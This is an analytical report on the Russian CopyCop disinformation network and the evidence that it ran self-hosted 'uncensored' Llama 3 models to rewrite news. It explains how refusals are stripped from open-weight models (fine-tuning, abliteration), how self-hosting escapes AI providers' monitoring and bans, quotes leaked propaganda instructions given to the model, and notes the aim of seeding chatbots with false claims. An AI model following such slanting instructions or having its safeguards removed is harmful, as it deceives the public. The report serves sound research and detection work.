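# CopyCop's use of self-hosted, uncensored Llama 3 models

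## The network, its operator and its path to its own AI server

CopyCop is a covert Russian influence network of fake news websites, most of which pose as local papers and broadcasters in Western countries. On 17 September 2025, Insikt Group, the threat research division of the security company Recorded Future, reported that the network was very likely writing articles with "uncensored" AI models on its own servers, and that the models were likely altered versions of Meta's Llama 3. Insikt Group's report, *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, covers this finding in about two pages and deals mostly with new sites and new target countries.

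CopyCop got its own AI server in the summer of 2024, and The Washington Post described it that October. A year after the move, Insikt Group added technical evidence of how the operators generate text and a short list of models they may be using.

Insikt Group treats CopyCop and Storm-1516 as one operation, but *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) uses Storm-1516 for the wider campaign and CopyCop for the websites that carry much of its material. The narrower sense of CopyCop suits a question about AI-written articles, because the articles appear on those websites.

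### Dougan, the CGE and the GRU

Insikt Group considers it very likely that John Mark Dougan operates the sites. Dougan is a former US Marine and Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow in 2016 and later won asylum and Russian citizenship. Insikt Group also assesses that he has support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow institute, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

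Dougan's link to the websites is the best documented part of the account. Researchers at Clemson University traced the internet address of DC Weekly, an early site in the network, to other domains connected with him. Sadeghi (2024), in *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, found that nearly all the sites shared a tracking identifier with a domain that leads back to Dougan's personal website. Sadeghi, an analyst at NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, also exchanged messages with him for months. On 31 March 2024 Dougan told her to wait for the news that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, King Charles's country home. The London Crier, one of the fake papers, then published that story.

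The main source on Dougan's funding and direction is a set of more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service obtained and showed to The Washington Post. According to the Post's story, which the Sun Journal also carried, the CGE subsidised and directed Dougan. The far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin founded the institute, and Valery Korovin heads it. The documents list its deputy director as Yury Khoroshevsky. Two European security officials told the Post that this is a cover name for Yury Khoroshenky, an officer in the GRU's Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political interference. The documents record payments from him to Dougan's Moscow bank account starting in April 2022.

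On 31 December 2024 the US government backed part of this account when it sanctioned the CGE and Korovin. In its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the U.S. Treasury said that the CGE had built a server for generative AI tools at the GRU's direction and with GRU money, some of which went towards rent for the apartment that housed the server. It published no evidence. Its description of the GRU unit also matches the Post's almost word for word, so the two accounts may well draw on the same documents and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence of the GRU's link to the server. The Treasury didn't name Dougan, and its reference to "U.S.-based facilitators" is an odd fit for a man living in Moscow. The claim that the GRU paid Dougan personally therefore rests mainly on the Post's reporting.

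The Council of the EU did name him when it sanctioned him in December 2025 for operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516. It gave as its reason that he is "publicly accused" of this work, so the sanctions add an official judgement but no new facts.

Dougan, Korovin and Dugin deny the story. Dougan told the Post that he was not behind sites such as DC Weekly and knew neither Korovin nor Khoroshenky. He also said that "no one sends me money for anything" and that someone must have fabricated the documents. Korovin called himself an academic interested only in ideas and described most of the claims as absurd. Dugin called any suggestion of an affiliation with the GRU "completely unjustified". Khoroshenky did not respond.

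Dougan's denials about the websites are hard to believe because he has contradicted them. In March 2024, after The New York Times wrote about several new sites in the network, he published a rebuttal on DC Weekly. Insikt Group's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) records that he claimed to own the new domains and denied only that they belonged to a Russian operation. But he has made no statement that contradicts his denial of GRU money, and whether to believe that denial depends on how much one trusts the documents and the Treasury.

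### What the websites are for

CopyCop sites mostly publish ordinary news that an AI model has rewritten, so that they look like working newspapers to visitors who browse them. Their purpose is to spread the fabricated stories they occasionally publish alongside it. Dougan described the principle in a 2016 social media post that Sadeghi found: "A fake-news site is nothing without real news."

To produce filler, software copies articles from real outlets, which have included Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French daily La Croix and the Russian state agency TASS. A model rewrites each article, translating it where necessary and adding a political slant that the operators specify in their instructions. The sites then publish it under an invented journalist's name. Insikt Group found in early 2024 that most of the sites seemed to post automatically every hour. Some DC Weekly articles were accidentally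 published with a score and a model's explanation of why the story mattered, which suggests that the operators also used a model to help select stories.

The instructions occasionally appear in the published articles. In one French article, Icard and colleagues found a ten-point checklist, written by the model, of its compliance with the instructions. The points included avoiding mention of other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Zelensky, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin.

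The fabricated stories follow a different route. A typical one begins with a video of a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist making an accusation. A CopyCop site writes it up as news, pro-Russian influencers and outlets share the article, and after some days people with no connection to Russia repeat it. In October 2023, for instance, DC Weekly alleged that Zelensky's wife had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. The evidence was a video interview with a supposed former employee of the shop, who was actually a student and beauty salon manager from St Petersburg.

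People have done most of the work on the fabricated stories, though the videos often use AI-generated faces or voices. Insikt Group thinks the CGE likely prepares them and Dougan sometimes does so himself. A site may sit idle, or post only rewritten news, until the operators need it for one of these stories. The dispute over Llama 3 therefore mainly concerns the rewritten news. A language model could also help draft a fabricated story, but the stray remarks that exposed the network come overwhelmingly from rewritten news.

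### Closed models, open weights and "uncensored" versions

Large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, do the rewriting. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of text how to continue whatever text a user supplies. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called parameters or weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send it requests and get answers back over the internet. Because the developer can see what people are asking for, it can notice when an account is turning out slanted news articles by the thousand and shut it off. OpenAI runs the models in ChatGPT this way.

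Llama 3 is an open-weight model, which means that Meta published its weights and anyone who downloads them can run, copy or change the model. Insikt Group calls it "open-source", a common but looser term, since developers who release weights often withhold the training data. Self-hosting means running such a model on a server one controls. The requests never reach an AI company, so no AI company can log them, refuse them or ban the sender, but the user has to find, pay for and maintain the hardware.

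Having a model's weights also allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Most uses are mundane, such as getting drafts in a law firm's house style. But developers normally train their models to refuse certain requests, and altering the model further can undo that. Hobbyists and small groups have released many versions of open-weight models in which they have trained out or suppressed most of the refusals. People call these models uncensored, and Insikt Group's two main candidates are public downloads of this sort.

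An uncensored model has largely lost its tendency to refuse requests, and it will write for one side as readily as for the other. A pro-Russian slant has to come from the instructions or from further fine-tuning on slanted text. Dougan was also interested in fine-tuning, and said at a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that he had asked TASS for access to its articles for this purpose.

### From OpenAI's models to a private server

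CopyCop first used closed models. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) dated when this began almost to the day, using a nearly complete record of DC Weekly's articles. Until 20 September 2023, they could trace every story to an article on another site, often the American outlet The Gateway Pundit or the Russian broadcaster RT. The operators had copied it word for word, at most swapping in their own site's name. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched an article elsewhere. One of the first reworded articles carried a notice that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it.

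The Post's chronology starts slightly earlier, reporting that by mid-2023 Dougan was producing material for DC Weekly and telling Korovin that he used AI to fill the site with translated Russian news, of "superlative" quality. This is hard to reconcile with the Clemson record, in which the stories from that summer are plain copies. Dougan may have been experimenting or boasting, or the Post may have combined remarks from different months. The September date is safer for the site's actual output, since Wack and colleagues worked from the articles themselves.

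The network began to run into trouble after the BBC and the Clemson researchers exposed DC Weekly as part of a Russian operation in December 2023. Early in 2024 a sister site, the Chicago Chronicle, went offline after about two weeks, the morning after Sadeghi asked Dougan about it. By spring, according to the Post, several of his sites were having technical difficulties, he had to find a new domain for DC Weekly, and the network was struggling to get access to Western AI systems. The Post did not identify the AI provider or explain what had gone wrong, though a ban is the obvious guess.

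Dougan responded by asking Korovin for money for a powerful server that could generate AI content without any Western technology. The network was already running some of its other tools itself. That spring, Insikt Group noticed that it measured its traffic with Matomo, a self-hosted open-source tool, where most publishers would use Google Analytics. Around the end of March, it had also set up its own video platform, possibly as a fallback in case YouTube removed Dougan's channel.

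Insikt Group's two reports from those months give a partial view of the models in use just before the change. The first, dated 9 May 2024, described many signs of "very likely use of OpenAI's LLMs". More than 90 articles on one British-themed site still contained the operators' instruction to rewrite the text from a conservative standpoint, against the Macron government's liberal policies. (*Incident 701* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also lists ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3 among Dougan's tools.) So closed models were not reliably refusing to add the network's slant, whatever trouble it had with them.

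Insikt Group's follow-up, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*, published on 24 June 2024, reported fewer traces of AI use on a large batch of new sites. The analysts took this as a sign that the operators were hiding it better, but they didn't name a model this time. A switch to another model could also have changed the traces, and the June evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

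The new server started up that summer, allowing Dougan to add more sites and revive a blocked domain. The Post quotes Khoroshenky telling Korovin, "We will not be beaten." Clint Watts, who led Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the Post that the more Dougan produced in-house, the less likely anyone was to detect him or cut him off from outside services. Two months later, the Treasury gave a narrower motive, saying the CGE built the server to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block its activity. A server in a rented apartment could reduce the network's dependence on both AI companies, which can stop the supply of articles, and web hosts, which can take down the sites that publish them.

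Neither account establishes which model the server ran. Insikt Group wrote in 2025 that its evidence "corroborates the Washington Post's findings" about an uncensored Llama 3, but the Post's story as printed in the Sun Journal mentions only a server and an "AI generator", and the Treasury mentioned only "generative AI tools". Insikt Group's dated clues for self-hosted Llama models all come from 2025, at least several months after the server began operating. The case for Llama 3 depends on those clues and on later tests by Icard and colleagues, which also pointed towards models from the French company Mistral.

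## Did CopyCop run uncensored Llama 3 models?

A language model almost certainly wrote CopyCop's articles, and there is good evidence that the operators ran one on hardware they controlled. The evidence that it was an uncensored version of Llama 3 is weaker. It consists mostly of a remark by Dougan and a date in one published article, and Insikt Group chose the two models it named as candidates largely because they were popular.

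### How sure Insikt Group is

Insikt Group words its judgements to match Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a US intelligence standard in which each phrase about likelihood stands for a range of probabilities. The ranges below come from the directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

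| Claim about CopyCop | Insikt Group's wording | Range under ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| It uses language models to rewrite news articles | "almost certainly" | 95–99% |
| It runs uncensored models itself instead of relying on commercial services | "very likely" | 80–95% |
| It runs an uncensored version of Llama 3 | "likely" | 55–80% |
| The model is dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b or Llama-3-8B-Lexi-Uncensored | "likely" in the key findings, "potentially" in the detailed discussion | 55–80% for "likely"; "potentially" is not on the scale |

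Insikt Group words the claim more firmly in the executive summary, where it writes without hedging of new evidence that CopyCop "uses" uncensored models based on Llama 3.

"Potentially" is the better word for the two named models, because CopyCop can't be more likely to have run one of them than to have run any uncensored Llama 3 model. Suppose the chance that it ran an uncensored Llama 3 model is 80%, the top of the "likely" range. The chance that it ran one of the two named models reaches 55%, the bottom of that range, only if an operator running an uncensored Llama 3 model had at least a 69% chance of running one of these two (0.55 ÷ 0.80). Insikt Group gives no argument for a figure that high.

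### What the clues show

The operators keep publishing articles with notes from the model left in, so there is little doubt that a model rewrites them. In June 2025 Silver City News, a CopyCop site, ran an "exclusive" claiming that a massive Russian attack on Ukraine was coming. It ended with a note that "this rewrite" aimed to be clear and concise. The network had invented the story, so a model sometimes handles its fabrications as well as ordinary news.

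The best evidence of self-hosting comes from an interview Dougan gave French media in June 2025. According to Insikt Group, he claimed to use self-hosted, uncensored models instead of commercial ones. The footage also showed a script with a function called restart_ollama(). Ollama is a program for running downloaded models on one's own machine, and restarting it only makes sense for someone who controls that machine. But Ollama runs models from many developers, and the function's name doesn't show whose models he used. The interview has since gone offline, so outsiders can't easily check Dougan's words or look for more of the script.

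Another clue dates from March 2025, when a subdomain of darkpulsar.ai displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with models they host themselves. Insikt Group ties darkpulsar.ai to Dougan's personal projects, and the Russian IP address that hosts it has also hosted CopyCop sites. Dougan had probably set up a private chatbot. However, Open WebUI can also connect to commercial services, and its chat interface is designed for a person typing rather than a program that rewrites news around the clock.

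These clues, together with the Post's and the Treasury's accounts of the GRU-funded server, make it reasonable to call the self-hosting "very likely". The claim that the models were uncensored has less support, because it comes from Dougan's own statements. The articles' slant adds little support, since OpenAI's models had also added a slant.

Dougan is also the only direct source for the name Llama. At the January 2025 round table in Moscow, he complained that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for training models from the Russian perspective. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama while describing his request to TASS for articles to fine-tune on. The way he talked about it makes it quite possible that he had run it, but he was describing what he wanted to build and didn't say which model was generating text for his sites at the time.

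Insikt Group gives no indication that TASS agreed to the request, or that CopyCop used a model it had fine-tuned itself. Other people made both of the named candidate models.

### From a cutoff date to two model names

On 19 February 2025, bayoucity.news, a CopyCop site posing as an American outlet, published an article that still contained the model's reply to its instructions. The reply offered a rewrite based on information up to "my knowledge cutoff of January 2023". A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff.

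Insikt Group used this date and Dougan's remark to look for an uncensored Llama model with a similar cutoff. It settled on Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters, as the base model and gave its cutoff as March 2023. It then named what it described as the two most popular uncensored versions on Ollama's model library and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The stated base model is wrong. Meta's page for Llama 3 8B gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, while its page for the newer *Llama 3.1 8B* gives December 2023. Both candidates are also built on Llama 3. Hartford, Atkins and Fernandes (2024) say in *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8b* that they fine-tuned their model from Meta-Llama-3-8B. Orenguteng, the developer of Lexi, started from Llama-3-8b-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Uncensored models built on Llama 3.1 exist, including Orenguteng's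 later version of Lexi and dphn's *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, but Insikt Group didn't name them.

Replacing Llama 3.1 with Llama 3 corrects the slip and makes the argument consistent again. The date in the article is then two months from the official cutoff instead of eleven.

Even so, the repaired argument isn't strong. The cutoff dates that models output for themselves are often wrong, as Insikt Group acknowledges. These dates come from training text, and people who alter models often train them on text generated by other models. For instance, dphn used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to augment the training data for Dolphin 3.0. A stated cutoff can therefore be left over from a different model. Insikt Group could have given Dolphin, Lexi and some unrelated models the same sort of request to see which of them output January 2023, but it doesn't report doing so.

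Ollama's page for *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3* shows a count of 942.6K, presumably downloads, so an operator searching there for an uncensored Llama would easily have come across it. Without better evidence, this popularity makes Dolphin a good first guess for any user of uncensored Llama models, but it isn't evidence about CopyCop.

CopyCop may have used a different model for its French articles than for the English article with the cutoff date. Meta intended Llama 3 for English and left developers to fine-tune it for other languages, but it lists French and German among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports. CopyCop set up at least 141 French sites in the first half of 2025, as well as pages in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A small Llama 3 model could have been used for all of these languages, but it would have been an odd choice.

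### Evidence from the French sites

In August 2026, Icard and colleagues published an independent test of the attribution, using only French articles. They collected 2,646 articles from 84 CopyCop sites exposed by Insikt Group and VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference. For comparison, they used 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from 12 sources in the Ouest-France press group. Both sets cover the year from 1 December 2024. CopyCop's sites were disappearing during the research, so the team gathered what they could still reach rather than a designed sample.

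They first searched the CopyCop articles for leaks, meaning traces of the instructions or of the model's replies to them, and found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. In all they counted 238 articles with leaks, about 9% of the collection:

- 115 contained comments on the task or the source text, such as a note that the original didn't mention Macron.
- 81 had the model posing as somebody, often an "expert with over 30 years of experience". Most of these came from one site.
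- 42 contained stray English.

These counts are approximate because another language model did the searching, and the researchers didn't check its results against human judgments. At least one of their examples of stray English, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", looks doubtful because it is the default text of a WordPress subscription box, and many CopyCop sites run on WordPress.

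The model's ten-point checklist of its own compliance is much better evidence. It appeared at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell and Jeffrey Epstein, and the full instructions were to:

1. extract the article
2. rewrite it in French
3. make it different while keeping the substance and characters
4. leave out other media
5. condemn Macron
6. condemn Zelensky
7. condemn Ukraine's military leadership
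8. focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentioned them
9. write positively about Putin
10. add nobody whom the source hadn't mentioned.

The source contained nothing about the French economy, so the model marked the eighth point as not applicable. It then reported that it had included a criticism of the economic system anyway.

Other articles in the collection are consistent with the same instructions. On average, 11% of the sentences in a CopyCop article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, as one would expect from an instruction to leave out other media. The CopyCop articles were also more subjective and more negative. Nearly 10% of them shared over half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. Some of these differences would separate even human-written propaganda from a mainstream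 newspaper, but the leaks leave little doubt that a machine rewrote the articles.

The checklist doesn't identify the model, because many chatbots could produce one like it. The article underneath doesn't read like the work of an uncensored model either. It repeats rumours about Mossad, but warns several times against conspiracy theories and against stigmatising Jews as a group. Models with their safety training intact often add such caveats, but an uncensored model might too, since removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to add caveats.

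### The rewriting test

To narrow down which model CopyCop used, Icard and colleagues used RAIDAR, a method that Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2024. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text, then measures how much has changed. Models tend to change AI-written text less than human-written text. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024) attributes this to the consistent structure of AI text, which other models also rate highly.

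The score for each rewrite is

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer text)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. An unchanged text scores 1 and a completely different one scores 0.

Suppose a model turns "Prices rose fast" into "Prices rose quickly". That takes seven edits (four letters replaced and three added), and the longer text has 19 characters including spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 7/19, or about 0.63. If the model had only added a full stop, the similarity would be 1 − 1/17, or about 0.94. RAIDAR treats a higher score as a sign of AI authorship, but it needs far more text than this to be useful.

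The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections seven times, with instructions such as "Polish this text in French", and averaged the scores. This took about 670 hours on high-end graphics processors, which limited how many models they could try. Three were Llama models: Dolphin, Lexi and Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other four were Mistral 7B, Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B by other developers), Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. If one of the Llama models had written CopyCop's articles, that model should change them less than it changed the newspaper articles.

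All three Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper ones. Mistral and Zephyr did too, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more, while Qwen showed no significant difference. Icard and colleagues concluded that the result supports Insikt Group's attribution to Llama 3 but also suggests that CopyCop may have used Mistral models.

This is weak evidence for Llama, because a Llama model would probably have changed the articles less even if another model had written them. *Variation is the Key* (2026), a detection study, again found that models change human text more than AI text when they rewrite it. Identifying the writer also requires assuming that a model changes its own text less than another model's. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) hypothesizes this, and uses it to guess a text's author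 by picking the model that changes the text least. By that rule, the largest gap in the CopyCop test would favour Mistral over Llama, if it favoured any model.

Icard and colleagues don't report testing the method on French articles of known authorship. Without such a test, nobody can say what Llama's scores would be if Mistral or ChatGPT had written the articles. They also didn't use any closed model as a rewriter, although RAIDAR would have allowed it because it needs only a model's output.

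Gemma's result is another reason for caution. The leaks show that AI wrote at least much of the CopyCop collection, so if all models edited AI text less, Gemma should have edited those articles less too, but it did not. The result must reflect how Gemma edits, or a difference between the collections other than who wrote them, such as the number of quotations. The overall gap was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores, though with some 5,000 articles it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

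The English and French evidence could both be right. CopyCop may have used Llama for its English sites and Mistral for the French ones, or switched between them during the year, since Ollama lets users change models easily. "Likely" seems fair for the claim that the network used Llama 3 at some point, mainly because of what Dougan said, but it is too strong for the claim that it used the two named models.

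### What would settle the question

Files from the server would be the most direct proof. Ollama labels each model file with an identifying code, so investigators could check a seized file against the public downloads of Dolphin and Lexi. A file that matched no public model might be CopyCop's own fine-tune. Server logs could show which model handled which articles, and when. Even the script in Dougan's interview might be enough, because a program has to specify a model when it uses Ollama. If the broadcaster kept its unused footage, that footage could show the model's name.

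Researchers without that access could look for a more specific fingerprint, such as the style of a model's stray comments or patterns that recur in its output, as Icard and colleagues suggest. The leaked checklist makes this practical. Researchers could find the original news stories, give them to Dolphin, Lexi, several Mistral models and a few closed ones with the same ten instructions, and count how often each model makes the remarks and mistakes that appear on CopyCop's sites. Before anyone relied on the result, researchers would need to show that the method identifies the right model for articles of known origin.

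## What running its own models gained and cost the network

Researchers disagree about how much the server helped CopyCop. In October 2024 a Washington Post story in the Sun Journal, citing Sadeghi, credited the server with "an explosion of new output" and more sites. It also reported that the network's audience had grown dramatically over the same months. A year later Insikt Group wrote that the network's methods had seen "only marginal improvements", and listed self-hosted models as one of them.

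These views are partly compatible, since Sadeghi was describing quantity and Insikt Group was describing methods. Insikt Group also calls the growth in sites a "significant expansion". But there is little evidence that the server greatly increased CopyCop's output or audience. CopyCop's best documented jump in output came in 2023, when it was using OpenAI's models, and its large audiences come mostly from fabricated stories that influencers share. The server's main benefit was probably that no AI company could cut off CopyCop's supply of text.

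### Counting the new sites

Insikt Group's figure of at least 200 new sites in 2025 is the sum of six groups:

| Group | Count | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| US sites | 35 | Fake local outlets, all with a registration date of 29 January 2025 |
| French sites | 141 | Fake French outlets, including many duplicate addresses |
| Imitation of France Télévisions | 1 | A copy of the French public broadcaster |
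| Truefact | 9 | Subdomains of one domain, posing as a fact-checking organisation |
| Canadian sites | 2 | A fake Alberta separatist movement and a fake Toronto newspaper |
| Others | 12 | Sites aimed at other targets, and Dougan's own projects |

In February 2025, Insikt Group had reported another 94 sites aimed at Germany's federal election. They bring the total to 294, which Insikt Group rounds up to 300.

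The number of separate sites is smaller. Insikt Group's list of French addresses has 139 entries, including the imitation broadcaster, but 37 of these are mirrors, which show an existing site's content at a second address. The twelve "others" include one address twice, and six of the remaining eleven are probably Dougan's freelance projects, such as darkpulsar.ai. Without the mirrors, the repeated address and his projects, about 150 sites remain. A few of those weren't new. The Toronto newspaper, for example, had already published a fabricated story about the German politician Friedrich Merz in July 2024.

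The expansion into new languages was also limited. Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili each appeared on a single Truefact subdomain. The Turkish and Ukrainian pages still had their WordPress template's default name, "The World Times".

When Insikt Group wrote its report, only six of the 35 US sites had carried CopyCop's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. Such sites can still be useful, because one fake outlet can serve as another's source. In June 2025, a site posing as Armenia's Green Party accused the French nuclear company Orano of plotting to bury waste in an Armenian national park. It cited "French media reports", linking to a CopyCop site from two days earlier.

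Site counts are a poor measure of what the server contributed, because registering a domain or installing a template doesn't require a language model. Sadeghi had already found 167 sites by May 2024, before the server started up. No one has shown that Llama wrote the text on all the newer sites. The stray remarks that Insikt Group quotes come from US-themed sites, and the French articles that Icard and colleagues tested could equally have come from a Mistral model.

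### The jump in output under OpenAI's models

Wack and colleagues provide the best measurements of what AI did for the network. They analysed 22,889 DC Weekly articles from April to November 2023, spanning the site's adoption of AI that September. The site's stray notice named GPT-3, but the model may have been a later one, since models often misidentify themselves.

After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down sharply in the two months before the change, so the researchers compared the new output with the busier period before that. They couldn't rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as adding staff.

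The articles' topics also changed, since the operators could now draw on outlets that didn't share their slant. Wack and colleagues used another model to score from 0 to 1 how strongly articles related to particular topics. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

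Their main measure of breadth is less convincing. They estimated what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share belonging to topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0. One split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69, using natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the researchers call almost double, although it is an increase of about 55%. More importantly, averaging the scores of individual articles measures how mixed each article is. A site could cover all 28 topics and still score 0 if every article stuck to one.

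The researchers then tested whether the larger volume had made the articles less convincing. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Participants rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and credibility ratings were almost identical.

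Morgan Wack found this surprising. "We might have expected more 'sloppy' content given increases in volume," he said in an interview for Dolan (2025), *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. The older articles were a fairly demanding comparison because people at established partisan outlets had written them. But the comparison used only ten articles from each period, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have hidden a modest difference.

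CopyCop therefore produced convincing text in high volume while it was still a customer of an AI company. Nobody has published a similar study of the move to its own server. A small uncensored model quite possibly writes less persuasively than OpenAI's models did, and the survey can't rule that out.

### How much computing the articles need

By May 2024 the network was publishing over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, which summarises Insikt Group's first report. That is about 4,400 a week. By comparison, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake social media accounts during the 2016 US election, had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation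 operations*. The agency's memes, comments and invented personas took more work than a rewritten news story, but the difference in output shows how little labour CopyCop's filler requires.

It requires little computing power too. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an article takes 250 tokens, or just under 200 English words, and the server writes 50 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a small model on one good graphics card. A month's output then takes:

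- 19,000 articles × 250 tokens = 4.75 million tokens
- 4.75 million tokens ÷ 50 tokens a second = 95,000 seconds, or about 26 hours.

Both assumptions could be quite wrong without changing the conclusion. If the articles were four times as long, the work would take about four and a half days. The model also has to process each source article and its instructions, but that is much faster than generating text. Even if half the attempts failed and the server had to repeat them, it would be idle for most of the month.

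Computing power doesn't limit an operation like this one, at least for text, because one modest machine could write several times as many articles as CopyCop published in early 2024. Dougan's request for a "powerful" server makes more sense if he also wanted to make images and video, which take far more computing than short articles. The Post described the AI generator he needed as a tool for making text, photos and video.

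The network had limited access to models in the spring of 2024, and its server solved that problem. Operations that still depend on closed models risk bans, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) illustrates.

### Errors and remaining dependence on others

Insikt Group thinks that using uncensored models is "likely a constraint" on the network, because they make it harder to publish articles consistently without giving the operation away. In one example, CopyCop's software prompted a model to return a rewritten article as JSON, a format that labels parts of a text, such as the headline and the body, so that a program can tell them apart. The model instead generated a message saying that the text seemed to be "a mix of different ideas and topics" and requesting more context. No one was there to answer, and the software published the message as an article.

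Removing a model's refusals can plausibly cause such failures. One common method, called abliteration, finds and suppresses the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with refusing. That can also weaken other abilities, such as following instructions. But a model with eight billion parameters may make these mistakes even with its refusals intact. The source text may also have been at fault, since software that copies web pages often picks up menus and fragments of other stories.

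It isn't clear whether the errors became more common after CopyCop stopped using OpenAI's models. Icard and colleagues found leaks in about 9% of the French articles, while Wack and colleagues describe leaked notes in only "a small number" of DC Weekly's AI-written articles. But the two teams searched in different ways, and OpenAI's models had left the operators' instructions in more than 90 articles on one British-themed site. A fair comparison would apply the same search to articles from both periods.

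The errors that reached readers mainly show that nobody was checking. A short program could reject any reply that wasn't valid JSON or that contained a phrase such as "as an AI chatbot". The operators have had since 2023 to add one, so either they lack the time or they don't think the mistakes matter much. They may be right that the mistakes don't matter much. The chatbot phrases help researchers recognise the sites, but most of the audience sees a fabricated story on social media and never browses the filler articles.

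The network still depended on many other companies while running its own model. Most of the 35 US sites used the American company Cloudflare to shield their servers, and Insikt Group is almost certain that they ran on a machine owned by Akamai, also an American company. The operators registered the French sites with at least 43 throwaway email accounts from Gmail, Proton Mail and Zoho Mail. Any of these companies could disrupt part of the network. The mirrors that CopyCop introduced in March 2025 protect against the loss of individual sites, which a language model can't do.

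### Where the audience comes from

The Post's figures for reach come from Sadeghi, who put the network's audience at 37.7 million in May 2024 and 64 million by October. The second figure counts all views since September 2023, and the first probably does too. If so, the total could only rise, and the increase doesn't by itself show that the network was becoming more popular.

The network's average monthly views rose by only about 12%. It gained 37.7 million views in roughly the first eight months, or 4.7 million a month, and another 26.3 million in the next five, or about 5.3 million a month. The increase came during a US presidential campaign, when interest in political scandal was bound to rise, and a single fake video could account for it. In October, a video accusing the Democratic vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of abusing a student received nearly 5 million views on X in less than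 a day. Researchers thought Dougan's network was probably behind it.

Insikt Group measures the network's reach in another way, using the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The scale has six categories, based on how far an influence operation has spread:

1. It stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading further on any of them.
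3. It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Insikt Group says CopyCop's stories "routinely" reach categories three and four, and have reached five before. The best-known category five story is the false claim that Zelensky had bought two luxury yachts, which members of the US Congress repeated as an argument against aid to Ukraine. This happened in late 2023, well before the network had its own server. The scale measures how far a story travels, so even a category five story may have changed few minds.

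Influencers account for much of these stories' spread. In July 2025, Insikt Group found two of them posting identical text about Moldova within 20 minutes of each other. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found in *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) that one especially active account, @DangerousThinking, appeared in 26 Storm-1516 campaigns. The account has averaged over 325 posts a day since May 2023, and almost 94% of the posts that the researchers examined from 2026 were retweets. Such an account may well be automated, but it has little need for a language model.

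High output is not enough to attract an audience. Insikt Group thinks Portal Kombat, a larger Russian network that republishes pro-Kremlin material, likely produces more than CopyCop, but it singles out CopyCop's stories for consistently spreading to several platforms. Only a few stories matter for this spread. According to the Odessa Journal's *Storm-1516*, NewsGuard attributed 24 false claims about the war in Ukraine to Storm-1516 in 2025, enough to overtake the state outlets RT and Sputnik.

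Volume might matter more than these figures suggest, because AI chatbots learn from text on the web and search it for answers. They may therefore treat a false claim that appears on many sites as well supported. In January 2025, Dougan spoke openly of wanting to influence AI models this way. Insikt Group takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots repeat CopyCop's claims or whether the filler makes them do so.

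### The campaign in 2026

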